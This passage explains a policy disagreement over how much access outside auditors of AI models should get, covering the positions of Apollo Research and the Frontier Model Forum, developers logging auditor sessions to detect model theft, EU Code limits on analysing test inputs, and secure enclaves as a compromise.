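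Hurel and colleagues recommend many of the same safeguards, including enclaves. The two sides therefore disagree less about how to protect a model than about who should decide what an evaluator needs. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as internal ones unless the company can show they don't need it. The Frontier Model Forum's approach would require evaluators to show they are ready for access before they receive it.

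Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and look for suspicious patterns in their queries to detect theft. But this would expose the auditor's prompts, which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne want to protect. The EU Code forbids developers to store or analyse test inputs without permission, so they would have to ask the auditor before monitoring sessions this way. An auditor who refuses might receive less access.

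With an ordinary API, the developer must either monitor the auditor's prompts or give up one of its main ways to detect copying of the model. An enclave could ease this conflict, because a strict limit on what leaves it would give the developer less reason to read the prompts.
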